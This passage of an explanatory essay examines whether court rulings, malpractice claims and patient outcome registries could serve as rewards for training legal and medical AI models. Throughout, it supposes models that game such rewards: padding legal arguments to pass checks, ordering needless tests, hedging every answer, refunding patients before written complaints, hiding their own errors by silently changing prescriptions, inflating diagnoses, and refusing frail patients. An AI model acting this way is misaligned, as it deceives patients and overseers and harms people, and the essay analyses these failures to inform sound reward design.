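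This suits deadlines, tax calculations and rules on who can receive a benefit. In German law, for example, a period of one month from 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a weekend or public holiday. A correct program gives the right date even if a judge once miscounted. Missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims against lawyers, according to figures from an Oregon body cited by Heydari and Leowald.

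Many legal questions need judgment as well as calculation. When American courts decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it, they consider five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The checker could confirm that an argument addresses all five in a valid order, but not whether a particular activity is economic. Heydari and Leowald reply that every ruling settles the answer for similar cases, so the checkable part of the law grows, though somebody still has to decide whether the next case is similar.

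A model could game this reward, although Heydari and Leowald argue that it couldn't because the checker accepts only what it can verify. A program can encode the wrong rule and still pass every test, a gap they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. A model could also satisfy the check for completeness by writing a few empty sentences about each factor. Heydari and Leowald haven't yet compared their design with other legal AI systems, so there are no results to set beside those from LEGIT or JPO.

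### Advice, drafting and strategy

*Legal∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far this kind of training carries over to other legal tasks. The researchers trained two Qwen models on Chinese criminal judgments and exam questions. Average scores rose by 8 to 10 points on the kinds of task the models had practised, but by only about 2 points on other legal exams. Scores on those exams started higher, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the gains may be smaller still in work such as meeting a client, which is much less like the training tasks than an exam is.

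Judgment prediction could help with the part of legal advice that forecasts a ruling, but clients bring contradictory documents rather than a judge's summary. Lawyers also need to tell clients about risks that probably won't materialise, such as an estimated 30% chance that the other side can show a claim was filed too late. A model trained like the one in LEGIT might leave out such a risk because mentioning it could weaken its main conclusion. It would also not be rewarded for spotting a good argument that both sides' lawyers had missed, because the court would not have discussed it.

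The results apply most directly to drafting judgments, which is close to what the models did. They apply less to briefs, because a brief argues for one side. If a developer rewarded briefs for matching the ruling, a model writing for the side that lost would learn to concede. The results apply even less to contracts, because most contracts never reach a court.

These experiments provide very little evidence about strategy, such as whether to settle or which witnesses to call. A judgment already reflects the choices the lawyers made. Suppose a homeowner loses a claim over a cracked wall because her lawyer never called the engineer who had inspected it. The judge may write only that she failed to prove the cause. A model rewarded for matching that judgment would learn to predict her loss, but it wouldn't learn that her lawyer should have called the engineer.

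## Does a malpractice claim show that care was negligent?

The homeowner who lost her case could sue her lawyer for malpractice. The new case would depend on whether a competent lawyer would have called the engineer, which the first court did not decide. Much of the research on whether malpractice claims identify bad work concerns medicine, where other doctors can read a patient's records and judge the care for themselves.

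### From injury to payment

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor fell short of the standard expected in the profession and that this failure caused an injury. Suppose two doctors prescribe penicillin without asking about allergies. One patient is allergic and nearly dies, while the other recovers from her infection. The doctors were equally careless, but only the first patient has a claim. If a developer rewarded a model for avoiding claims, the model would get the full reward whenever its carelessness happened to do no harm.

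A malpractice claim starts when the patient, often through a lawyer, sends a written demand for compensation. The doctor's insurer then collects the records and consults medical experts before deciding whether to settle. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. On average, patients filed two years after the injury, and the claim took another three years to close. One claim in three closed at least six years after the injury. Only 15% of claims went to a verdict. Patients won 21% of the verdicts but received money in 61% of the claims that ended out of court.

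### Patients who never claim

To find out how often negligence leads to a claim, researchers have to start with patients rather than claims. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, they reviewed about 30,000 records of patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* (Brennan, Leape and Laird, 1991) estimated that negligence injured 27,179 of the state's 2.67 million hospital patients that year, or about 1%. The researchers then searched the state's malpractice claims for the patients in the sample. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) reported that only eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim. The estimated share for the whole state, after weighting the sample, was 1.53%. Most of the claims from patients in the sample concerned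 care that the reviewers hadn't considered negligent.

Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with 14,700 hospital records from 1992, in two states where patients sued about half as often as in New York:

| Reviewers' opinion | Claimed | Didn't claim | Share claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injury | 4 | 157 | 2.5% |
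| No negligent injury | 14 | 14,525 | 0.1% |

The 2.5% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only four claims, and its confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 4.9%. But it is close to New York's result. A newer study, *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting*, used incidents reported by hospital staff instead of researchers' reviews, and also found that these incidents explained only a minority of claims.

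Suppose that 2% of negligent cases and 0.1% of sound ones draw a claim, and that a developer gives a reward whenever there is no claim. Then 98% of negligent work earns the reward and 0.1% of sound work loses it. J, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for worthless ones, is

1 − 0.98 − 0.001 = 0.019

A model trained with GRPO would learn almost nothing from this reward. If it writes 16 treatment plans, each followed by one of 16 similar patients, and 1% of its plans are negligent, each plan has about a 0.12% chance of drawing a claim. In 98% of such groups of 16, nobody would claim, so all the plans would earn the same reward and the model wouldn't change. Even if every plan were negligent, nobody would claim in 72% of groups. The rare groups with a claim would usually have only one, and five times out of six it would concern a sound plan, in which case training would push the model away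 from good care.

Negligent plans are still 20 times as likely to draw a claim as sound ones, so with enough patients the reward would favor sound plans. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) compares claims to a screening test for a rare disease, in which most positive results are false. A hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year, 200 of them negligently, can expect about four claims from those 200 and 20 from the rest. If it halves its negligence, the total falls only from about 24 to 22, while chance alone changes it by about five from year to year. The hospital would struggle to tell from claims that its care had become much safer, and the developer of a medical model would have the same trouble with the model's plans.

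The reviewers' opinions are also uncertain. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert compared three separate reviews of 500 records. Agreement on whether negligence had injured the patient was only 0.19 to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because negligence is rare, a few wrong labels have a large effect. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.5% of sound cases as negligent, about half of the 1% of cases they labelled negligent would be errors. Patients would then have claimed in about 4% of the truly negligent cases instead of 2%, but J would still be only about 0.04.

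Some patients are much less likely to claim than others. Studdert and colleagues found in 2000 that Colorado patients who suffered a negligent injury and didn't claim were on average 19 years older than those who sued. The patients who didn't claim were also more likely to have Medicare or Medicaid, and their injuries were more often minor. A developer who treated the absence of a claim as evidence of good care would get very little warning that a model was careless with elderly patients.

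### When somebody does claim

Verdicts are much more informative once a claim exists. In a 2006 study, Studdert and colleagues had doctors from the relevant specialty spend an average of 1.6 hours on each claim file and judge whether a medical error had caused the injury. The doctors found an error in 63% of the claims. Patients received money in 73% of the claims with an error and in 28% of those with an injury but no error. If payment counts as the unfavourable verdict, the false negative rate is 27% and the false positive rate is 28%, so J is about 0.45.

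Payment also became steadily more likely as the evidence of error grew stronger:

| Evidence that an error caused the injury | Claims paid |
|---|---|
| Little or none | 19% |
| Slight to modest | 32% |
| Close call, probably no error | 52% |
| Close call, probably an error | 61% |
| Moderate to strong | 72% |
| Virtually certain | 84% |

The amounts contain some information too. Patients who received money averaged $521,560 if the reviewers had found an error and $313,205 if they hadn't.

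These results seem to conflict with the studies that started from patients. In Utah and Colorado, 14 of the 18 claims (78%) involved no negligence, while 37% of claims in the 2006 study involved no error. Part of the difference may be that the earlier reviewers had only hospital records, while the later ones had the insurer's whole file, including what had come out during the dispute. The later reviewers also looked for "error", which isn't quite the legal definition of negligence, and they could see whether the insurer had paid. The researchers told them to ignore the payment, but if it influenced them, payments matched the quality of care less closely than the study reported.

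A J of 0.45 would be enough for training if errors were random. A developer might therefore train a reward model on closed claims and use it to score new treatment plans. This would avoid the five-year wait and the groups with identical rewards.

But closed claims cover an unusual set of patients. Suppose a developer collects 500 claims about headaches that doctors didn't investigate. In almost all of them, the patient turned out to have a tumour, a bleed or an infection, because patients with harmless headaches had no reason to sue. The claims leave out the many thousands of patients with the same symptoms whose doctors correctly sent them home. A reward model trained on these claims could learn that every headache needs a scan. It would have the same problem as the ECG models that learned only from catheterised patients.

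Diagnosis is also where the 2006 reviewers agreed least. A second doctor checked a tenth of the files, and agreement on whether there had been an error was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. A language model can't perform surgery, so much of its medical work would be in diagnosis, where experts find it hardest to say what counts as an error.

### Judging care by how it turned out

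Experts who review a claim normally know what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether this knowledge affects their opinion of the care. They took 21 real cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong, causing either a temporary or a permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random between two sets and asked 112 anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care.

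The researchers changed whether the injury in a case was temporary or permanent, but kept the doctor's actions the same. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome may not be enough. Baron and Hershey (1988) told people how medical decisions and gambles had turned out, then asked them to rate the decisions. People rated the same decision as better thought out when the result was good, even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) found that 42 anesthesiologists agreed more often than chance on whether care had been appropriate. Such agreement doesn't rule out this bias, since reviewers could agree partly because they all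 know that the patient died.

Reviewers who don't know about a lawsuit can reach different conclusions from the expert witnesses in it. *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases*, in the Spokane Journal of Business, describes an experiment in which 31 radiologists read scans without knowing that one came from a malpractice suit. The expert witnesses in that suit had identified three spinal injuries that the original radiologist allegedly missed. Two of those injuries appeared in none of the 31 radiologists' reports. The suit had ended in a settlement, so a developer who treated payment as proof of negligence might have penalised a reading that all 31 radiologists would have shared.

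Outcome bias would do less harm if the reward counted every outcome. A sensible decision sometimes ends badly, but over thousands of patients luck averages out, and the better treatment plan gets a higher average reward. But malpractice claims arise almost exclusively from bad outcomes, mostly severe ones. In the 2006 study, 80% of claims involved death or a significant or major disability. Suppose one drug relieves severe pain for 999 patients in 1,000 and permanently injures the other, while a weaker drug leaves all of them in pain but injures nobody. Many patients might reasonably choose the first drug. A model penalised for claims would learn to prescribe the second, because the injured patient might sue and patients with untreated pain probably wouldn't.

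### Charm

Whether an injured patient sues may depend partly on how the doctor behaved toward them. Levinson and colleagues (1997), in *Physician-patient communication*, recorded ten routine visits with each of 124 doctors, some with no past claims and some with at least two. Among primary care doctors, those without claims spent longer with each patient, an average of 18.3 minutes compared with 15.0. They also explained more often what would happen during the visit, laughed and joked more, and tended to ask more about the patient's opinion. The researchers found no such differences among surgeons.

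The researchers recorded the visits after the claims, so the claims themselves might have made some doctors more guarded. Spending more time with patients and asking their opinions could also improve diagnosis, in which case fewer claims would partly reflect better care. But The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, cites a 1994 study in which reviewers found no difference in the quality of treatment between frequently sued and never-sued doctors.

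A model that talks to patients could learn to be friendly much more easily than it could learn to recognise a rare disease. Some of what it learned would be useful, such as explaining what to expect from a treatment. But if friendliness reduces claims whether or not the treatment is right, training will reward it in both cases. A patient who likes and trusts the model may also be slower to get a second opinion when its advice is wrong.

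### Tests, referrals and warnings

Doctors can also protect themselves by ordering tests the patient probably doesn't need, known as defensive medicine. This practice is hard to measure because nearly all American patients can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US military's health system. Active-duty service members treated at military hospitals couldn't sue for malpractice, but their families could, and so could service members treated at civilian hospitals.

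The researchers used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They compared service members treated on and off base, using family members and retirees to allow for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also looked at what happened when hospitals on bases closed and many service members moved to hospitals they could sue. Both methods suggested that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research, adds that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. There was no sign that they did worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions.

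The effect could differ elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried and service members are healthier than most people. Congress has since created an exception to the ban on service members' claims (Boerger, 2023, *Captive to Negligence*). Still, this is unusually direct evidence that the threat of a claim changes what doctors do without measurably helping their patients.

A model trained to avoid claims would probably order even more tests, because it wouldn't have to arrange them, wait for the results or face an annoyed patient. An unnecessary scan can do harm, for example if it reveals a harmless lump that leads to a risky biopsy. But the patient may be grateful that somebody checked, whereas a patient whose tumour was missed has an obvious reason to sue. Referring everyone to a specialist would also protect the model from claims, since the specialist would then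 make the decision that a patient might later sue over.

The easiest protection for a model would be to hedge by ending every answer with advice to go to hospital if anything gets worse. This warning would help to defend it against almost any claim. But a patient who has seen the warning under advice about a sore thumb may ignore it under advice about chest pain.

### Keeping a doctor's name off the record

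The most obvious archive of malpractice verdicts in the United States is the National Practitioner Data Bank. Congress created it in 1986 to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state and hiding their past. Insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf, and hospitals must check the Data Bank before letting a doctor practise there and every two years afterwards. By late 2000 it held almost 173,000 malpractice reports, according to *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

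There are enough reports to train a reward model, but they often omit whether the care was negligent, which is what a developer most needs to know. GAO read 250 of them, and 239 didn't mention whether anyone had considered the standard of care when the claim was resolved. Only one gave the finding. By law, a settlement doesn't create a presumption that malpractice occurred.

Doctors also try to keep their names out of the Data Bank. In an arrangement known as the "corporate shield", a patient who has sued a doctor and a hospital agrees, as part of a settlement, to drop the doctor from the claim. The hospital then pays, and nobody reports the doctor. Plaintiffs' lawyers said that doctors often insist on this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Questions Database That Tracks Disciplined Doctors*. When GAO investigated, the agency that runs the Data Bank could not tell how common the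 arrangement was.

The agency proposed a rule against the practice in 1998 but withdrew it in 2009, according to the campaign group Public Citizen's *‘Corporate Shield’ Loophole Violates Federal Law and Jeopardizes Patient Safety* (2014). In 2016 the agency rejected the group's petition to close the loophole. However, its guidance on doctors who own one-person companies requires a report if the patient dropped the doctor's name as a condition of the settlement (NPDB's *Medical Malpractice Payments and Sole Shareholder Employees*). Public Citizen thinks the shield has probably contributed to a fall in the number of reported payments, because more doctors now work for hospitals. If so, a change in employment could look like an improvement in care in the records used to train a model.

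The Data Bank can also penalise doctors who did nothing wrong. *The Distortive Effect of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Medical Malpractice* (Maliha, 2019) describes an emergency doctor in South Carolina who answered a distress call from his hospital's intensive care unit. The patient was left brain-dead, and the insurer settled in the names of seven people, including the doctor's. The insurer relied on a lawyer's opinion that a law protecting emergency volunteers didn't apply, and didn't examine the doctor's medical judgment. A model trained on the resulting Data Bank report could learn that it is safer not to help with another doctor's emergency.

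Maliha argues that fear of a report makes doctors fight claims that they would otherwise settle, which delays payment to injured patients. He also lists ways to pay a patient without triggering a report. A doctor can use his own money or refund the patient's fee. He can also pay after a spoken complaint, because only written demands legally count as claims. An AI system that handles complaints for a clinic and loses reward for every reported payment could learn to offer a quick refund before the patient has put anything in writing or found out how serious the injury is.

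Some hospitals encourage doctors to tell patients about mistakes and apologise. Maliha points out that the reporting rules work against these programmes, because a doctor's disclosure can end up in the Data Bank while an apology from the hospital as a company doesn't. A medical model rewarded for avoiding claims would face a similar conflict when it detected its own mistake. Telling a patient that it misread last month's blood test would let the patient get the right treatment, but would also give them grounds for a claim. The model could keep its reward by changing the prescription without saying why, and the patient may never find out about the mistake.

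## Do patient outcome registries show which care was better?

Malpractice records leave out nearly every patient who received careless treatment and didn't sue. Outcome registries avoid this gap because hospital staff enter every patient who has a particular operation or illness, whether or not anyone complains. One of the largest is the National Database of the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS), an American professional body. It began in 1989, and about 95% of US heart surgery programmes now take part, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026).

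### From a patient's chart to a hospital's score

Suppose a 74-year-old woman with diabetes and weak kidneys has a coronary bypass, in which a surgeon uses a vessel from elsewhere in her body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Hospital staff record her age, illnesses and test results, the details of the operation, any complications, and whether she died within a set period. In *Procedural volume as a marker of quality for CABG surgery* (2004), an analysis of the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) database, that period was the hospital stay or 30 days, whichever was longer. Under that rule, she counts as a survivor if she goes home after a week and dies on day 31. Auditors compare a sample of entries with patients' charts, which can expose an unreported death or an invented diagnosis.

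Raw death rates would make hospitals that take the sickest patients look bad. Statisticians therefore use earlier patients' records to estimate each new patient's risk, usually with a formula like this:

risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as her age, and each b measures how strongly that fact went with death in the past. Adding up the risks of all a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, and the hospital's score is

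O/E = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

If a hospital's 400 patients had an average 3% risk of death, the hospital could expect 12 deaths. If 9 died, its O/E is 0.75, or 25% fewer deaths than expected. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 1.42, so the hospital could also be worse than average.

Nobody in this process judges the care of any one patient. A surgeon can do everything right and lose a patient, or make a serious mistake that the patient survives. Suppose 2% of patients die after good care and 3% after poor care, and a developer rewards survival. Good care then misses the reward 2% of the time and poor care earns it 97% of the time, so

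J = 1 − 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.01

This is even lower than the 0.019 for malpractice claims. But if the risk adjustment works, most of the error is luck, which averages out over enough patients.

### How many patients are enough?

To tell two death rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For death rates of 2% and 3%, n is about 3,800. The 439 hospitals in the 2004 analysis averaged about 300 bypass operations a year, so two of them would each need more than 12 years of operations to show that one had a death rate half as high again as the other's.

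Larger differences can be detected with fewer patients, but for some operations most hospitals still don't have enough. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004), in *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, calculated how many operations a hospital must do for a doubled death rate to be detectable. Bypass surgery required 219 operations, and 90% of hospitals did that many. Hip replacement, which patients rarely die from, required 2,668, and fewer than 1% of hospitals did that many. Only 2% of hospitals did enough operations on the pancreas, and only 1% did enough on the oesophagus.

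Results for individual surgeons are even noisier. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* examined published figures for bowel cancer surgery in England, where the median surgeon performed 55 operations over three years and 3% of patients died. After 55 operations, a surgeon whose patients died at three times the normal rate would have only about a 20% chance of being flagged. A stricter rule wrongly flags fewer good surgeons but also misses more bad ones. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* calculated that under a rule that wrongly flags only one surgeon in 1,000, a surgeon with 50 operations would need more than five times the average death rate to be flagged.

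A hospital with no recorded deaths may not provide better care. Dimick also studied hospitals that had reported no deaths for an operation, and found that for most operations their later patients died about as often as patients at other hospitals. For pancreatic cancer surgery, their later death rate was higher, at 11.2% compared with 8.7%, according to MDedge's *hospital mortality reports are not always best measure*. These hospitals did fewer operations than the others, so they were more likely to have no deaths by chance.

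Registries show differences in outcomes more clearly when statisticians group hospitals together. *Influence of Facility Size on Perioperative Outcomes in Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy* used a Japanese registry to study 14,152 patients who had keyhole surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. Hospitals treating fewer than 10 such patients a year had an O/E of 1.37 as a group, compared with 0.62 for those treating at least 30. The 487 small hospitals had only about 11 patients each in the data, so the registry could show that they did worse as a group but not which of them were bad.

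An AI system could benefit from the same pooling. If 100 hospitals that each do 300 bypass operations a year randomly assigned their patients to one of two versions of a model, each version would have its 3,800 patients within about three months. A surgeon can't gather results that fast. But this would compare only the two versions as a whole. To learn which of 50 differences in their advice had mattered, a developer would need far more patients.

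### What New York's report cards changed

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" show how people respond when a registry's numbers affect their reputations.

A hospital can improve its O/E by raising its expected deaths, without saving any more patients. Suppose 8 of its 400 patients die and the formula expects 8. If staff start recording lung disease in 60 more patients, and the diagnosis adds 2 percentage points to each of those patients' predicted risk, expected deaths rise to 9.2 and the O/E falls from 1.00 to 0.87. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that New York hospitals recorded several risk factors much more often once publication began. Some of the new entries may have been accurate diagnoses that staff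 had previously left out, but even those would have improved the hospitals' scores without any change in the surgery.

Surgeons can also turn away patients who are likely to die. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of these, 900 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other 100 are frail, and 10 of them would die with surgery and 20 without it. The formula can't see how frail they are and expects only 5 deaths among them:

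| | Operate on everyone | Refuse the frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 28 | 18 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 23 | 18 |
| O/E | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Deaths among all 1,000 | 28 | 38 |

If the surgeons refuse the frail patients, their score improves but ten more people die. The registry doesn't record those deaths because it includes only patients who had the operation.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the formula accounted for everything the surgeons see. Bad surgeons may do almost as well as good ones with healthy patients, so avoiding sick patients hides the difference. And a surgeon who fears a bad reputation more than she values a good one will avoid patients whose results are hard to predict. In one survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said that report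 cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Dranove and colleagues studied elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, so that the study would include patients surgeons refused. A heart attack is an emergency that usually puts people in the nearest hospital, so report cards should hardly affect who is in this group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. After publication, surgeons did more bypasses, with a larger share of them on healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, which should have helped, but costs rose and patients did worse overall, especially the sicker ones. The estimated rise in the average death rate was about 0.45 percentage points, which *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review,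 describes as statistically marginal.

A Duke University team reached the opposite conclusion. Using Medicare data, it found that results "improved markedly" in New York and that access to surgery didn't decline (California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*). *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006) found that patients who chose a hospital or surgeon with a top published score were about half as likely to die as those who chose one near the bottom. Few patients seem to have used the scores, since high ones didn't bring hospitals or surgeons more business. But 20% of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypasses after publication, compared with 5% of the rest, according to MDedge.

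Both sides could be partly right. Only 16% of the elderly heart attack patients had a bypass in 1994, and those who did made up about a quarter of elderly bypass patients. Surgery could have improved for people who had it while others lost access to an operation they needed. Dranove and colleagues also measured only the first few years, too early to capture the full effect of the worst surgeons leaving. A developer who looked only at the registry would see the improvement and miss most of the possible harm.

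Similar patterns appeared with other treatments. Karen Joynt and colleagues reported in 2012 that doctors were less likely to open heart attack patients' blocked arteries with a catheter in states that published the results, although overall death rates were similar. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood were less likely to get a mechanical pump in those states. Neither comparison proves that publication caused the difference, and some of the treatments doctors avoided may have been futile.

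Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than their illnesses predict. Readmission rates fell, and supporters credited the penalties. Christopher Ody and colleagues argued in 2019 that much of the apparent fall came from a change in billing forms, which let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Even when hospitals reported honestly, the extra diagnoses made patients look sicker and raised the number of readmissions the formula predicted.

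A model that writes admission notes and is rewarded on O/E could learn to list every diagnosis the chart might support. If it also advised on who should have surgery, it could learn to find reasons not to operate on frail people. Each refusal might sound cautious, and any deaths that resulted would not be counted in the model's O/E.

### Why a helpful drug can look deadly

Comparing hospitals doesn't tell a developer which treatment to reward. For that, the developer has to compare patients who got different treatments, and doctors don't choose treatments at random. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors give fluids through a vein, and if those aren't enough, drugs called vasopressors that tighten the blood vessels. Suppose 1,000 patients' records look like this:

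| Patients | Deaths with vasopressors | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Less ill | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All | 164 of 500 (33%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |

The drugs reduce deaths in both groups, but patients who get them die more than twice as often overall as those who don't, because doctors give the drugs mostly to the very ill. This is called confounding by indication. A model rewarded for patient survival, without adjustment for how ill the patients were, would learn to withhold the drugs.

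The correction is easy if the records show who was very ill. But a doctor may start the drugs because a patient's skin has turned grey and clammy, which nobody enters in the database. Two patients with identical records can then have very different chances of survival, and the one who got the drugs will usually be the sicker one. More records won't solve this because they would leave out the same information, just as records of more bail hearings wouldn't show which defendants had come to court with their families.

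### The AI Clinician and its successors

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They grouped the conditions of intensive-care patients with sepsis by similar measurements. For each group, they used reinforcement learning to estimate which combination of vasopressor and fluid doses would lead to the highest survival. Patients died least often when their doctors gave doses close to the ones the AI would have chosen.

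That finding could have arisen even if the AI's dosing advice was useless. A patient who responds normally gets ordinary doses, while a patient who keeps getting worse may get extreme ones. If the AI recommends ordinary doses, its advice will match the treatment of patients who were already likely to do better. Omer Gottesman and colleagues were among the researchers who warned that such results were unreliable, because of hidden differences between patients and because few patients were treated as the AI would have treated them.

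In a 2025 study in the medical journal JAMA, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues examined the narrower question of when doctors should add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to the usual first one. Their model recommended adding it earlier and for more patients than doctors did. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations were less likely to die, after adjustment for recorded differences. Limiting the question to one drug makes it easier to find comparable patients, and testing the rule at many other hospitals makes a fluke less likely. But the doctors who added vasopressin early may also have been more attentive in other ways, and only a trial that assigns the timing at random could rule that out.

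### Testing a new treatment policy on old patients

A policy, in this field, is a rule that gives a treatment for each state a patient might be in. Estimating how well a new policy would have worked from records of what doctors did is called off-policy evaluation. One method gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would probably have chosen. Each patient's weight is the product, over all the decisions in her stay, of

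probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the doctors' policy

Suppose a stay involves ten decisions and the new policy matches the doctors' choices half the time. Only about one patient in 1,000 will have had the treatment it recommends at every step. In a test set of 500 patients, there may be none, and any who match will largely determine the estimate. The other main method trains a model to predict how patients would have done under the new policy. It can use data from every patient, but its predictions are mostly guesswork for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

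*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart these estimates can be. Its system, R-LLMC, starts with a small language model trained to imitate doctors' decisions. Every four hours, the language model assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. The system draws eight suggestions using these probabilities, and a separate numerical model, the critic, picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The critic was trained on which patients lived and died.

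Pei and colleagues chose not to train the language model on survival, partly because of the credit assignment problem. When they replaced the language model with a numerical model that also imitated doctors, using the critic to choose among its outputs again raised the estimated value. So the gain came from the critic, and the system is weak evidence that a language model can learn medicine from patient outcomes.

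On the researchers' scale, survival is worth 1 and death −1, with a small discount for longer stays. They estimated each policy's value for 500 patients in two ways. The "combined" estimate uses both the weights and a predictive model, and the other uses the predictive model alone:

| Policy | Combined estimate | Predictive model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 |
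| Numerical method similar to the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The policy related to the AI Clinician scores better than the doctors on one estimate and far worse on the other. The value of −1.498 for random doses is impossible, since even a policy that killed every patient would score no lower than −1. R-LLMC is the only policy in the table that beats the doctors on both estimates. Its lead on the combined estimate is 0.214, with a confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

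But that gain is suspiciously large. If we ignore the discount, a value of v corresponds to a death rate of (1 − v) ÷ 2, so R-LLMC would have cut deaths from about 17% to 6%. Adjusting the doses of two standard treatments is very unlikely to do that. Pei and colleagues warn against reading the values as changes in mortality, because few patients received treatment resembling the new policy's and doctors may have acted on information missing from the records.

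At a second hospital, with 571 patients, R-LLMC's advantage shrank to 0.058 and could have been due to chance. Random doses there scored the same as the doctors' doses, 0.330, probably partly because the researchers had adjusted every policy to stay closer to what the hospital's doctors did. Still, an evaluation that gives partly random doses the same score as doctors' doses can't show that a new policy is safe.

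R-LLMC also writes an explanation of each dose, but only after the critic has chosen it, so a persuasive argument can't influence the choice. The explanation doesn't show why the critic chose the dose, because the language model that writes it isn't given the critic's estimates. In one example, the system recommends continuing the highest level of fluids for a patient with stable blood pressure who has already had a lot of fluid. A doctor can spot the problem from the measurements on the screen, but a fluent justification beside them could make it easier to miss.

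### Which outcome should earn the reward?

Using survival as a reward requires deciding when to measure it. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue for counting deaths only up to discharge from intensive care. They say that if a model stabilises a patient who then dies 60 days after going home, penalising the model could teach it that discharging patients is a mistake. But with this cutoff, the model would also get full reward for a patient who left intensive care too early and died on the ward the next day.

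A developer can give rewards sooner by using measurements such as blood pressure. Xu and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for keeping blood pressure within a certain range may learn to give whatever raises it. Vasopressors raise it immediately, whether or not the patient is recovering. Xu and colleagues instead had a language model write reward formulas that combine several measurements, give old readings less weight and penalize each intervention. They chose among the formulas partly by how well the rewards tracked survival in past patients, so confounding could still affect the choice.

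A reward based on survival is also the same for a patient who walks out of hospital and one who leaves on permanent dialysis. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tries to capture the difference by using a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the discharge summary, with survivors scoring 3 to 5 depending on how well they recovered. A second model learns from pairs of patients to give higher rewards to the treatment decisions made for the one with the better score. In estimates from old records, the resulting policy led to more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcomes alone, with similar mortality.

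This brings human judgment back into the reward. It also brings in outcome bias, because the doctor who writes the summary knows how the patient did. The scale also gives 1 to a rapid death that treatment might have prevented and 2 to a slow, largely irreversible one. That may describe past care fairly, but a model could raise its reward by prolonging a death it couldn't prevent.

### Forecasting patients and treating them

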